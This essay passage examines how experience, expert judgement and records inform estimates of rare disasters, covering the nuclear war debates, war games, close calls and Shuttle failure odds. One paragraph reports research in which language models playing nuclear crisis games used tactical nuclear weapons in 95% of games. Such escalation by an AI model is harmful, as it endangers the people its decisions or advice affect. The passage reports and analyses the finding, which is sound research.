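| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
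| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The third pair most resembles a decision about safety. A student could accept a small certain loss, like paying for insurance, or take a 10% chance of a loss more than ten times as large. Most of those who had read the probabilities accepted the certain loss, while most of those who had pressed the buttons took the gamble. Across the six pairs, the two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average.

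Much of this came from bad sampling. The typical student pressed the buttons only fifteen times, about seven times per button. In the fifth pair, 18 of the 25 students never drew the prize of 32. Across all the pairs, 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the insurance example, all twelve students who saw the large loss less often than expected chose to gamble, but only six of the other thirteen did.

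The same arithmetic applies to careers. If 1,000 keepers each watch a different dam for twenty years, and each dam has a 1% chance of a flood every year, about 818 of them will never see one. The other 182 will see at least one, so their own records will suggest a yearly risk of 5% or more. The average of all 1,000 records is correct, but a single keeper chosen at random will probably never have seen a flood. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of childhood vaccination, where the chance of a seizure is about one in 14,000 according to official figures. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93% chance of never having seen one.

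Psychologists have disagreed about whether small samples fully explain the effect. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that sampling error was the cause, but Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argued that the effect goes beyond it. The largest review, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018), pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The average gap between the groups was 9.7 percentage points, much smaller than in the original experiment. When people chose between a gamble and a certain outcome, the gap was about 20 points and grew as the rare outcome became rarer. It nearly vanished when both options were gambles.

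Small samples were the largest cause of the gap. People who could stop when they liked drew a median of 20 outcomes, and in 36% of trials they missed at least one possible outcome. But the gap still averaged 14.8 points in studies that reduced or removed sampling error, for example by making people draw 100 outcomes. Wulff and colleagues also picked out trials in which people happened to see nearly the true frequencies, and found a gap in five of the six problems they could check. One suggested cause of the remaining gap is that people give more weight to recent outcomes, which seldom include a rare event. Of 21 studies, ten found this effect, nine did not, and two found the reverse.

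These experiments mostly used small-stakes gambles, and the rare outcomes in the original one had probabilities between 2.5% and 20%. A reactor operator's situation is very different, because a one-in-a-million accident is something the operator will almost certainly never see. The experiments also give no reason to trust the instincts of people who know a risk only from reading about it, since they tend to choose as if a rare outcome were more likely than it is. A practitioner who has never seen the disaster may give it too little weight, and an analyst who has spent a year reading about it may give it too much, even if both would write down the same probability.

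### Near misses that feel like successes

Near misses often strengthen this tendency, even though they should correct it by letting people learn about a disaster without suffering one. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space project. The mission succeeded in one version of the story, failed in another, and was saved only by luck in a third. People rated the lucky manager about the same as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the manager whose mission failed.

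In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley had participants make risky decisions themselves. Two groups received the same figures on past failures, and one also read a paragraph about near misses. Participants then entered daily operating decisions on a computer, with estimates of wheel damage to guide them. Those who had read about the near misses chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

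An operator can sometimes reasonably lower her estimate of a risk somewhat after escaping harm. If she doesn't know whether a storm has a 40% or a 10% chance of wrecking her vehicle, the chance that it survives three storms is 22% at the higher figure and 73% at the lower, so its survival favours the lower figure by about 3.4 to one. But if she already has good evidence that the figure is 40%, the risk from the fourth storm is still 40% after three lucky escapes, and she would be mistaken to feel safer.

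*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimate the danger the next time. A visible reminder of harm can prevent this. In a hurricane experiment reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), people who learned of an earlier near miss with no bad consequences were less likely to protect themselves than people who knew of no near miss. Those who learned of one with obvious bad consequences did not become complacent. Harmless near misses seem to reduce precautions by making people more optimistic in general, without changing their appetite for risk.

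AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* says that safety professionals are nearly alone in routinely treating near misses as warnings before anything bad has happened, which is a reason to consult them. The 2008 experiment with NASA staff suggests that not everyone who works on a dangerous system does this, and NASA's managers tolerated damaged O-rings on the Space Shuttle before the Challenger accident. When a practitioner describes a near miss, it helps to ask what prevented harm, because the incident is some evidence of safety if a barrier worked as designed, but evidence of danger if it was luck, such as a change in the wind.

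### Testing experts on questions that have answers

Another way to deal with unreliable judgement is to replace it with a formula. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared formulas with expert judgement. The formula was better in 63 studies, the experts in eight, and there was no difference in 65. But a formula needs a body of similar cases, and conditions unlikely to change and make it obsolete. An unprecedented disaster offers no such cases, so somebody still has to make a judgement, though we can at least test that person.

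The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a well-known form of expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists. Along with the questions that matter, each specialist answers test questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. A dam engineer might have to estimate last year's highest water level at a reservoir she has never visited. She gives low, middle and high values, chosen so that she thinks the true level has a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 5% chance of being above the high value, and an even chance of being above or below the middle one.

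If she is well calibrated and answers twenty test questions, about one true value should fall below her range and one above it, with nine in each half of the range. Suppose instead that four fall below, four above, and six in each half. Cooke's method calculates how often a well-calibrated person would do this badly or worse through bad luck. The answer is about 0.6%, and this becomes her calibration score. A colleague whose results match the expected pattern exactly scores 100%. (For each of the four bands, the calculation multiplies the observed share by the logarithm of the observed share over the expected share. It adds up the results, multiplies the total by twice the number of questions, and compares the product, here 12.4, with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.)

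The method also scores how informative a specialist's ranges are, because anyone can be right by giving very wide ones. A specialist's weight in the group's combined answer is their calibration score multiplied by their informativeness score, or zero if their calibration falls below a cut-off. Narrow ranges can't make up for bad calibration. Even if the engineer's answers are twice as informative as her colleague's, she gets only about 1% of his weight.

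Cooke and his co-workers have checked the method by using some of the test questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to score the group's combined answers. In most of the studies they examined, the weighted group did better overall than a group in which everyone counted equally. It did better because its ranges were narrower; its calibration on the remaining questions tended to be slightly worse.

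This supports the method for questions that resemble the test questions, but questions about an unprecedented disaster may not. Every test question must have an answer, so it must be about something that has happened or soon will. Expertise is also fractionated, so an engineer can be excellent at estimating water levels and have no skill at judging whether a wall will collapse. The method is also much better at testing ranges for ordinary quantities than very small probabilities. If an expert gives each of 300 unrelated accidents a one in 10,000 chance of happening this year, and none of them happens, the rule of three shows only that their average chance is below about 1%. To support her figure, she would need to make 30,000 such judgements and have none of the accidents happen. Forecasting tournaments on AI face the same problem.

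A poor result is therefore more informative than a good one. If an expert's ranges for water levels are much too narrow despite years of feedback, we have little reason to trust her judgement about the wall, on which she has had no feedback. If she does well on water levels, that objection no longer applies, but we still lack evidence that she can judge the wall reliably.

### What practitioners see that analysts miss

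An outside analyst still needs the practitioners. Safety researchers distinguish work as imagined, which is the version in manuals and design drawings, from work as done. An analyst who has only the manual may calculate the risk of a system that differs from the real one. At a dam, for example, the manual may say that two people open the gates, when for years one of them has stayed in the office to answer the telephone. The keeper may have a crowbar ready for a gate that sticks, which makes the dam safer than the analyst believes. Or somebody may have taped over an alarm because it went off every night, which makes the dam more dangerous.

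Details like these can greatly change an estimate. Suppose that either of two motors can open the gates, and that each fails one time in 100. An analyst who assumes that they fail independently will put the chance of losing both at one in 10,000. The keeper knows that both motors run off one damp fuse box, which fails one time in 200. The real risk is therefore about fifty times the analyst's figure. The keeper has the best reason to worry, even after twenty years without an incident, but he may never have mentioned the fuse box because nobody asked.

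Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe's book *Managing the Unexpected* (2001) is about what researchers call high-reliability organisations. Its examples are aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and firefighting crews, according to *Mars Dead or Alive* (2023), a US National Wildfire Coordinating Group learning guide that lists the book for firefighters. Weick and Sutcliffe argue that such organisations treat small failures as signs of larger trouble and let the person who knows most about a problem decide what to do, whatever that person's rank. The evidence that these sensible-sounding habits prevent catastrophes is harder to assess, because researchers chose the organisations largely for having so few accidents, which may partly have been luck.

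Practitioners' judgement may be especially useful when something looks wrong to them. Kahneman and Klein consider the ability to notice that a situation is abnormal a mark of real expertise, and point to physicians who realise that a case fits no familiar diagnosis. A feeling that all is well can be much weaker evidence. Suppose a fire commander becomes uneasy in 60% of buildings that are about to collapse and in 5% of those that are not. Unease is then twelve times as likely if the building is about to collapse, while calm is only about 2.4 times as likely if it is not. This applies to dangers he has had a chance to learn about. If nobody has met the danger before, even his unease may be a false alarm, but it gives investigators somewhere to look.

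Klein's "premortem" is a quick way to collect this knowledge. A team describes its plan and then imagines that it has ended in disaster. Everyone takes two minutes to write down why, and a facilitator goes round the room collecting the reasons. People find more faults when they treat the failure as certain, and those who kept quiet about their doubts as the organisation committed to the plan now have permission to voice them. The exercise produces a list of ways the plan could fail, without probabilities. Analysts can then estimate how likely each one is, but their estimates will leave out any failure that nobody wrote down.

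## How did nuclear strategy judge arguments from experience?

Around 1960, career military officers in Washington began to share decisions about weapons with civilians whose experience was in mathematical analysis. Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, recruited young analysts from the RAND Corporation, the Air Force's research institute, including the economist Alain Enthoven. Enthoven told the broadcaster WGBH in 1986 that before McNamara, officers worked out what forces the country needed without regard to cost, while a civilian controller watched the budget and kept out of military questions. Enthoven's new Systems Analysis Office examined both military needs and costs. Time's *Defense* reported that his "dispassionate, cold analysis" infuriated generals when he was 32.

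According to a much-repeated story, a general told Enthoven that a civilian had no business judging plans for nuclear war, and Enthoven answered that he had fought just as many nuclear wars as the general had. *General, I Have Fought Just as Many Nuclear Wars as You Have* (Kaufman, Paine and colleagues, 2012), a history of nuclear forecasting, takes its title from the line. The evidence that Enthoven said it is thinner than its fame suggests. The American Historical Association (2012) quoted the line without naming a speaker when it introduced the history to its members. The story does not appear in American Heritage's *Why the Military Can’t Get the Figures Right*, a mid-1980s interview in which Enthoven talked at length about professionals who think they know best. It is safest to treat the exchange as an anecdote, though the quarrel behind it was real.

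The retort is sound as a remark about nuclear war itself, since neither man had experienced one. Prager and Kaptanoglu (2022) make the same point about present-day debates, in which they think everyone is an armchair general. But a war plan also contains many claims about ordinary operations. It might assume that 80% of the bombers can fly on a given morning, that their crews can take off within fifteen minutes of an alarm, and that half the bombers will get past the enemy's defences. A general who had run alerts for ten years could correct the first two figures and say something useful about the third, but he knew no more than Enthoven about what the Soviet leaders would do after the first explosion.

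### What a lifetime with bombers taught

Enthoven had a better argument than the retort. He argued that experience can train people to solve a problem that is no longer the main one. Air Force leaders such as General Curtis LeMay had developed successive bombers, each able to fly higher, faster and farther than the last. This made sense while fighter planes were the chief threat. In the late 1950s they wanted to continue the series with the B-70. But RAND's studies had found that the greater danger was now a missile attack on the few airfields where the bombers were parked, and speed would not protect them on the ground.

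The officers replied that bombers, unlike missiles, could take off on a warning and come back if the alarm was false. As Enthoven told American Heritage, his office answered that the bombers had to take off on a warning only because they were so vulnerable. The Kennedy administration put its money into Polaris submarines and Minuteman missiles in concrete silos, both of which could survive a surprise attack. LeMay's generation was right about fighters, but their experience had no bearing on a threat that had appeared since they acquired it.

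The analysts did some of their best work by collecting better records than the officers had, which didn't require a theory of nuclear war. Official comparisons in the 1950s listed about 175 Soviet divisions and 16 American ones. The Soviet army had about two million men and the American army about one million, so by that count the American army would have had more than five times as many men per division. Enthoven's staff began counting soldiers, tanks and guns instead of divisions, and found that the two alliances had about the same number of soldiers in central Europe.

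The dispute did not split strictly between officers and civilians. Glenn Kent, a brigadier general, analysed ways of limiting the damage from a nuclear attack for the Pentagon's research directorate, according to his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*. When a colonel complained in American Heritage's *Military Vs. Civilian* that civilians had usurped the roles of generals and admirals, Enthoven defended his choice of one fighter plane over another by saying that experience had shown it to be right and that many Air Force pilots privately agreed. Fighters had flown in real wars, so even Enthoven thought pilots' opinions of them were worth seeking.

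### Kahn's theory and Wilson's precedents

Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist, became famous for describing nuclear wars in detail. Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* explains that his subject seemed to call for theory because nobody had fought the kind of war he was studying. In 1965, Kahn granted that two nuclear weapons had been used, but thought nuclear war was still so remote from experience that historical analogies were hard to draw. He argued that strategists therefore had to base many of their doctrines on "abstract and analytical considerations".

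The journalist Fred Kaplan thought this left the civilian strategists with a lot of theory and very little data. In *Realistically imagining the unimaginable*, an undergraduate thesis at Columbia, Li (2018) defends one of them, William Kaufmann, against this charge. In 1954 the Eisenhower administration threatened "massive retaliation" against Soviet aggression, possibly with nuclear weapons. Kaufmann objected that the threat was not credible, partly because the United States had just suffered heavy losses in the Korean War without using them. This argument from precedent was reasonable, because American leaders had actually had to decide in Korea whether to use nuclear weapons in a small war.

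Ward Wilson, a critic of nuclear deterrence, thinks strategists should have relied much more on precedent. In *Military Wisdom and Nuclear Weapons* (2013), he contrasts Kahn's abstractions with the pragmatism of officers, who reason from what has happened. His main example is Hiroshima. Two days after the bombing, Army intelligence told General George Marshall that the atomic bomb would have no decisive effect within 30 days, but Japan offered to surrender within the week.

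Wilson counts that forecast as a success, although it looks like a failure, because he believes the Soviet Union's entry into the war, not the bomb, made Japan surrender. Japan's Supreme Council declined to meet about Hiroshima on 8 August but was discussing surrender within hours of learning that Soviet troops had attacked. Hiroshima was also less exceptional than people assume, ranking second in deaths, sixth in area destroyed and seventeenth in the share of the city destroyed among the 68 Japanese cities that American aircraft bombed that summer. Historians still disagree about how much each event contributed to the surrender, so judging the officers' forecast requires taking a side.

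Wilson also cites the American war plan of 1948, which called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on about 70 Soviet cities. The planners expected the Soviet army to invade Europe anyway and a long conventional war to follow. They had just fought a world war, and Wilson thinks their judgement deserves respect.

The planners' experience was a useful guide in 1948, when one atomic bomb did about as much damage as a very large fire raid, and they knew what cities and armies could endure after such raids. It became less useful as the weapons grew beyond the scale of anything they had seen. A one-megaton warhead releases about 67 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb and destroys roughly sixteen times the area by blast, and the superpowers later built tens of thousands of warheads of various sizes. In 1955 the head of the US Navy, Admiral Robert Carney, was still predicting that after the first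 exchange "tough people would carry on across the radioactive ashes". Wilson acknowledges that the nature of the war changed once missiles replaced bombers.

We can also use history to see how people judged earlier weapons when they were new. In a 1948 lecture reprinted in *Studies of War* (1962), the physicist Patrick Blackett recalled that French artillery rapidly overcame Italy's castles and knights after 1494. Some people concluded that guns would decide all future wars, but Machiavelli argued that they were wrong. If we class the atomic bomb with other new weapons, we should expect people at the time to exaggerate how much it changes. But this pattern is weak evidence about the bomb, because no earlier weapon could have destroyed both sides' cities in an afternoon.

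### War games as a substitute for war

Armies have long tried to make up for missing experience. *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* (Hanley, 2017) traces modern war gaming to the early nineteenth century, when Prussia created war colleges to supplement what officers learned in the field. Kahn called his invented crises "ersatz experience". The idea, as *The Only Winning Move* (Mechanical Dolphin, 2020) explains it, is that someone who has worked through a made-up crisis can compare a real one with it.

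*Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, a study of RAND's archives, compares two such games that RAND built in the mid-1950s. The mathematicians tried to reduce international politics to quantities for a table of moves and payoffs. Players used nuclear weapons several times in their game. In one session the United States and the Soviet Union dropped hydrogen bombs on each other in their early moves, and a third player, representing the Middle East, then occupied them both. The social scientists designed a freer and more realistic game in which players took the roles of governments, and nobody ever used a nuclear weapon. W. P. Davison, who described the sessions afterwards, said that players felt a "crushing responsibility", and that people who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised.

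The study attributes the restraint to realism, which engaged the players' emotions. That is plausible, but the two games also had different players. To separate the effect of the design from that of the players, RAND would have needed to put mathematicians in the realistic game and social scientists in the abstract one. Whichever explanation is right, someone who saw only one game would have come away with a confident and possibly wrong idea of how nuclear crises end.

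Caution in a game is also hard to interpret as evidence about real leaders. Players may hold back because colleagues are watching, or take risks because nobody will really die. If they would behave the same way whether real leaders were cautious or reckless, their behaviour is not evidence about real leaders, however many times the game is repeated. Playing the game can still change the players. After a game about a crisis over Berlin in the Kennedy years, one participant wrote, "It's very hard to get a war started." According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The rewards of being wrong about nuclear war* (2013), a summary of the history by Kaufman and colleagues, the American officials realised they would not be willing to fight over the city.

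The same summary gives an example of a simulation whose results favored the organization that ran it. Early war games suggested that Soviet missiles would destroy American bombers on the ground. After the Strategic Air Command, which operated the bombers, gained responsibility for the national nuclear war plan in 1960, its computer simulations found new weaknesses in the Navy's carriers and missile submarines. These findings strengthened the case for buying more bombers.

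A few war games can be checked against what later happened. In the 1960s LeMay and other senior officials played out the coming war in Vietnam in the Pentagon's Sigma games. The Hoover Institution describes their forecast of how the war might go as chillingly accurate. But one success among many games, remembered because it was a success, does not show that games in general forecast well. Several of the players also had some experience of the kind of war fought in Vietnam. Games about nuclear war have a further problem. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that nobody can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him", so a game can include only the surprises its designers and players think of.

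Researchers have recently replaced the human players with AI. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading language models play nuclear crises against one another, and the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that this is evidence about language models and not about human leaders. War games are useful because human players bring professional habits and unstated beliefs, and can explain their decisions afterwards. Panda and Reddie suspect that the models escalate partly because published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than backing down or accepting defeat.

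### Why peace is hard to explain

The historian Francis Gavin sums up the available data on nuclear war as "two, nine, and zero", for two bombs used, nine nuclear states and no nuclear wars between them. In *The Uncertainty of the Unthinkable* (2023), Peter Scoblic writes that leaders may have avoided war because they feared retaliation, as deterrence theory predicts, but they may also have been lucky. He says we don't know how much each contributed, and that it is much harder to explain why nothing happened than why something did.

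A third possibility is that nobody wanted to attack, so there was little to deter. A shopkeeper who installs an alarm and has no burglaries can't tell whether the alarm deterred burglars or none would have come anyway. In a letter to the journal Inference, the strategist Bruno Tertrais cites interviews conducted after the Cold War in which Soviet officials said their political leaders had never discussed launching a first strike. If that is true, some of the years that people count as successes for deterrence were not tests of it.

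The risk of war in a given year depends on how often serious crises occur and how likely each one is to end in war. If a crisis comes once in ten years and has a 10% chance of ending in war, the annual risk is 1%. It is also 1% if a crisis comes every year and has a 1% chance of ending in war. The probability of eighty years of peace is about 43% in the first case and 45% in the second, so we can't tell from the record which is right. But if the next ten years bring five crises, the chance of war is 41% in the first case and 5% in the second.

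The length of the peace doesn't settle the overall risk either, since eighty years without nuclear war favour an annual risk of 0.1% over 1% by only about two to one. Experts have nevertheless been very confident. Scoblic quotes a RAND report from the late 1980s that called the American debate "theological" because nobody could test the debaters' claims. In that decade, one side was certain that Ronald Reagan's arms build-up would cause a nuclear war, and the other was equally certain that only the build-up would prevent one. Tetlock began his fifteen-year study of expert forecasts because he couldn't see how anyone would find out which side was right.

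### The dispute over close calls

Since no crisis has ended in nuclear war, both sides have looked for evidence in near misses. Two of the best known happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Its commander, Valentin Savitsky, reportedly ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear-armed torpedo. Firing it required the consent of three senior officers, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded Savitsky to surface and wait for orders from Moscow. Scouras (2021), in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, calls this perhaps the most serious incident of the Cold War and notes that it became public only in 2002. For forty years, experienced Americans judged how safe the crisis had been without knowing about this incident.

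The other episode, as Wilson tells it in *Rethinking the Utility of Nuclear Weapons* (2013), began when an American U-2 spy plane on a routine flight to collect air samples near the North Pole had a navigation failure and strayed 300 miles into the Soviet Union. Soviet fighters took off to shoot it down, and American fighters took off from Alaska to escort it home. Because of the crisis, ground crews had replaced the American fighters' ordinary missiles with nuclear ones, so a pilot who met a Soviet fighter would have had nothing else to fire. The American and Soviet fighters never met, which Wilson attributes to chance.

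Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) is the classic statement of the pessimistic view. Sagan compared two theories with the history of American nuclear operations. One holds that well-run organisations can operate dangerous systems safely for a very long time, and the other that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly connected. He found that the second fitted better, partly because safety measures and backups sometimes created dangers of their own. In the U-2 episode, for example, arming the fighters with nuclear missiles was a precaution. More recently, Benoît Pelopidas has argued that scholars and officials underestimate the role of luck and so are too confident that leaders can manage a nuclear crisis.

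Tertrais draws the opposite conclusion from the same history, in a 2017 article on close calls and again in his letter to Inference. He argues that the technical, procedural and human barriers to accidental or unauthorised use worked as intended, and that luck is not needed to explain why nobody used a nuclear weapon. Several presidents toyed with the idea, but he thinks none came close to ordering it. He makes a partial exception for the submarine, though even there he questions why one torpedo would have had to lead to the end of human life.

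Each side is right about part of the submarine case. The three-officer rule was a barrier, and it worked as designed. But whether the third officer would object depended on who held the post, and we don't know how many others would have done as Arkhipov did. The U-2 case gives Tertrais less support. The account includes no barrier that kept the fighters apart, and the danger passed because the pilots didn't find each other.

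Counting close calls helps less than one might expect in estimating the risk of nuclear war. If historians know of twenty in eighty years, all of which ended safely, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1 in 22 chance of ending in war. At one close call every four years, the annual risk is about 1.1%. If a newly opened archive then reveals twenty more that ended safely, the rate doubles to one every two years, but the chance that the next one ends in war falls to 1 in 42, so the annual risk is about 1.2%. The estimate barely changes because the discovery shows that close calls were more frequent but also less dangerous on average.

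The details of a single episode can matter more than the number of episodes. If nineteen of the original twenty close calls each had a 1% chance of ending in war and the submarine incident had a one-in-three chance, it accounts for almost two-thirds of the total danger. A historian who can explain what stopped the torpedo from being fired therefore improves the estimate more than one who finds another incident of faulty radar.

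The newly released evidence also changed views of how a war might start. Cold War planners concentrated on a massive surprise attack and designed forces that could survive one. Scouras thinks accidents, false alarms and misunderstandings were arguably more likely to lead to nuclear use than a deliberate choice to gain some advantage. Most of the people who ran the system had spent years preparing for what may have been one of the less likely disasters.

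### Commanders who drew opposite conclusions

People who have held the same posts in charge of nuclear weapons don't tend to agree about how dangerous the weapons are, which suggests that the work itself doesn't show it. General Lee Butler commanded the Strategic Air Command and then its successor until 1994, and in 1996 he publicly called for the abolition of nuclear weapons. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, later said that luck had prevented a nuclear war. In 2007 another former defence secretary, William Perry, joined the former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and George Shultz and the former senator Sam Nunn in calling for a world without nuclear weapons. Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, and John Deutch, a former CIA director, replied later that year that the goal was a fantasy.

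Some of this disagreement is about values. Two commanders could agree that the annual risk is 0.5% and still disagree about whether the protection deterrence offers is worth that risk. Tertrais compares nuclear deterrence to driving to work, since commuters accept a small chance of death for a daily benefit. Butler might have accepted Tertrais's probability but rejected the comparison, because a driver does not put whole countries at risk.

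Former officials' experience also goes out of date. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans in the 1960s, warned for decades that the system was on a hair trigger. Tertrais thinks Ellsberg's knowledge was partly obsolete. Between 1957 and 1968, some American commanders had advance authority to use nuclear weapons if they couldn't reach the president, but Tertrais finds no evidence that anyone has such authority today. In the 1990s, the Clinton administration told its forces not to rely on launching missiles on a warning alone. These are good reasons to discount Ellsberg's description of current procedures, but they do little to weaken his testimony about how people behaved under the procedures he knew.

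People still in their posts have more recent knowledge but less freedom to share it. Deterrence works only if an adversary believes the threat is real and the forces are under control. Panda and Reddie note that governments' public statements systematically overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, while officials probe the limits of that willingness in private. A serving commander would therefore express confidence in the system even if he had doubts, so his public assurance is very weak evidence that the system is safe. A retired commander's statement that he was frightened is somewhat stronger evidence, though the retired commanders who speak out may not be typical.

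### Putting a number on the risk

Several researchers have tried to estimate the probability directly. The simplest method is to ask specialists. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar's office asked 85 experts on national security and the spread of weapons to estimate the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years.

Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, broke the problem into steps in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008). He considered only a war that grows out of a crisis like the one over Cuba. He counted three events in fifty years that could have started such a crisis, or 6% a year, and gave each a one in three chance of doing so. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that the crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same chance that this would lead to full-scale war. Multiplying the four figures gives his range of 0.02% to 0.5% a year.

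Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Karl Hostetler (2013) modelled a different path, in which American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch their missiles. They combined data on past false alarms with assumptions about how often the two countries would be in a crisis and how leaders would respond. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute went back to asking people. It asked 110 specialists and 41 "superforecasters", who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments, to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people by 2045.

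| Estimate | Event | Result | Roughly per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar survey, average | Nuclear attack anywhere, including by terrorists | 29% in ten years | 3.4% |
| Hellman | Full-scale war after a Cuba-like crisis | 0.02% to 0.5% a year | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Barrett, Baum and Hostetler | US–Russian war after a false alarm | About 1% a year, with a very wide range | 1% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median specialist | At least ten million deaths | 5% by 2045 | 0.24% |
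| Forecasting Research Institute, median superforecaster | At least ten million deaths | 1% by 2045 | 0.05% |

Much of the spread arises because the estimates cover different events. A terrorist bomb in one city would have counted only in the Lugar survey. Hellman's figure covers only the path through a Cuba-like crisis, so if his steps are right, the total risk must be higher.

It is more telling to compare the steps that rest on records with those that rest on judgement. Hellman could count the events that might have started a crisis, though there were only three. He had no record of nuclear crises leading to nuclear use, or of limited use leading to full-scale war. His highest figure is 25 times his lowest, entirely because of those two steps. Barrett and his co-authors had the same difficulty. The armed forces can count false alarms, but no leader has ever launched missiles because of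 one, so the probability that a leader would do so has to be estimated some other way.

Later events have done little to show which estimates were accurate. The ten years after the Lugar survey passed without a nuclear attack. The chance of that was 71% if the survey's average answer was right, and 98% if the true chance of an attack was only 2%, so the absence of an attack favours the lower figure by about 1.4 to one. If no catastrophe happens by 2045, that will favour the superforecasters' 1% estimate over the specialists' 5% by even less. A catastrophe would favour the specialists' estimate by five to one.

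The superforecasters have a track record, which is an advantage over a panel chosen for its seniority. But they built it mostly on questions that resolved within a year or so and often had answers other than "nothing happened". Forecasting sites also publish odds on narrower nuclear questions. Scoblic reports that Metaculus consistently put the chance of Russian nuclear use in Ukraine during 2023 below 0.5%, while about three-quarters of Americans had told pollsters in 2022 that they feared a Russian nuclear strike on the United States. Neither happened in 2023. Good results on such forecasts, like good results on Cooke's test questions, are only weak evidence of skill at judging a catastrophe.

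Scouras surveyed estimates of the risk of nuclear war for the Johns Hopkins volume, including the Lugar survey and the Doomsday Clock. He considers all of them questionable because they rest on either intuition or very simple analysis, and he doubts that anyone can estimate the risk with a useful degree of certainty. But he points out that governments already act on a view of it. The cases for missile defences and for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals both depend on a belief that deterrence might fail, which people have usually reached by intuition. He would rather they examined that belief by combining historical cases, structured questioning of experts, step-by-step models like Hellman's, and the study of complex systems.

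He gives three practical rules for asking experts about risk. The question must state a period, because even a small annual risk becomes large over a long enough time. The expert must give a range as well as a figure, even though people are bad at judging how wide it should be, because otherwise readers will assume the uncertainty is negligible. Nobody should simply multiply the probability by the number of deaths, because a 0.1% chance of 100 million deaths and a 100% chance of 100,000 deaths have the same product but call for different policies.

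Hellman proposed that leading scientific bodies estimate how often deterrence can be expected to fail. His proposal eventually led Congress to order a study from the National Academies, and Scouras served on the committee. Their report, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), compares the strengths and weaknesses of the available methods and examines the assumptions behind American strategy, but it does not give a probability of nuclear war.

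## What did operating records reveal before the Shuttle and reactor accidents?

The Space Shuttle and nuclear power reactors both had accidents that were unprecedented when people first estimated their likelihood, so we can check those estimates against what happened. Nobody can yet do this for estimates of the risk of nuclear war. After the accidents, investigators searched flight reviews, fault reports and memos to see what the people running each system had known beforehand.

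### A thousandfold disagreement about the Shuttle

Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, on the Shuttle's 25th flight, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, compares estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight, which range from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher risk estimates, and managers gave the very low ones. If the risk were 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

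The 24 safe flights before the accident could not settle the disagreement. A run that long had a 79% chance of happening if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and an almost 100% chance if it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers believed. The record therefore favoured the managers' estimate by only about 1.3 to one.

Other records were more informative. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and that special care with parts and inspection might bring it below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each Shuttle used two such rockets. NASA officials objected that Ullian's rockets had carried no crew, and that with people aboard the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant it was close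 to 1 or ought to be. NASA did take more care with crewed rockets, which gave the officials a reason to choose a different reference class, but Feynman had already allowed for extra care.

Engineers also disagreed about how likely the Shuttle's main engines were to fail. Those at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, put the chance at 1 in 10,000, while NASA's engineers at the Marshall center put it at 1 in 300. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable, and NASA's managers again said 1 in 100,000. Feynman made his estimate from the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three of those failures in the second half. If they had only one more serious failure in the next 250,000 seconds, equivalent to 500 missions for one engine, the risk would be 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

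The Shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and NASA lost Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. The probability of two losses in 135 flights is 24% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, and less than one in a million if it is 1 in 100,000. The full record therefore favours the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 by about 260,000 to one. By 2005, NASA's rough estimate was also about 1 in 100, according to The New York Times (2005).

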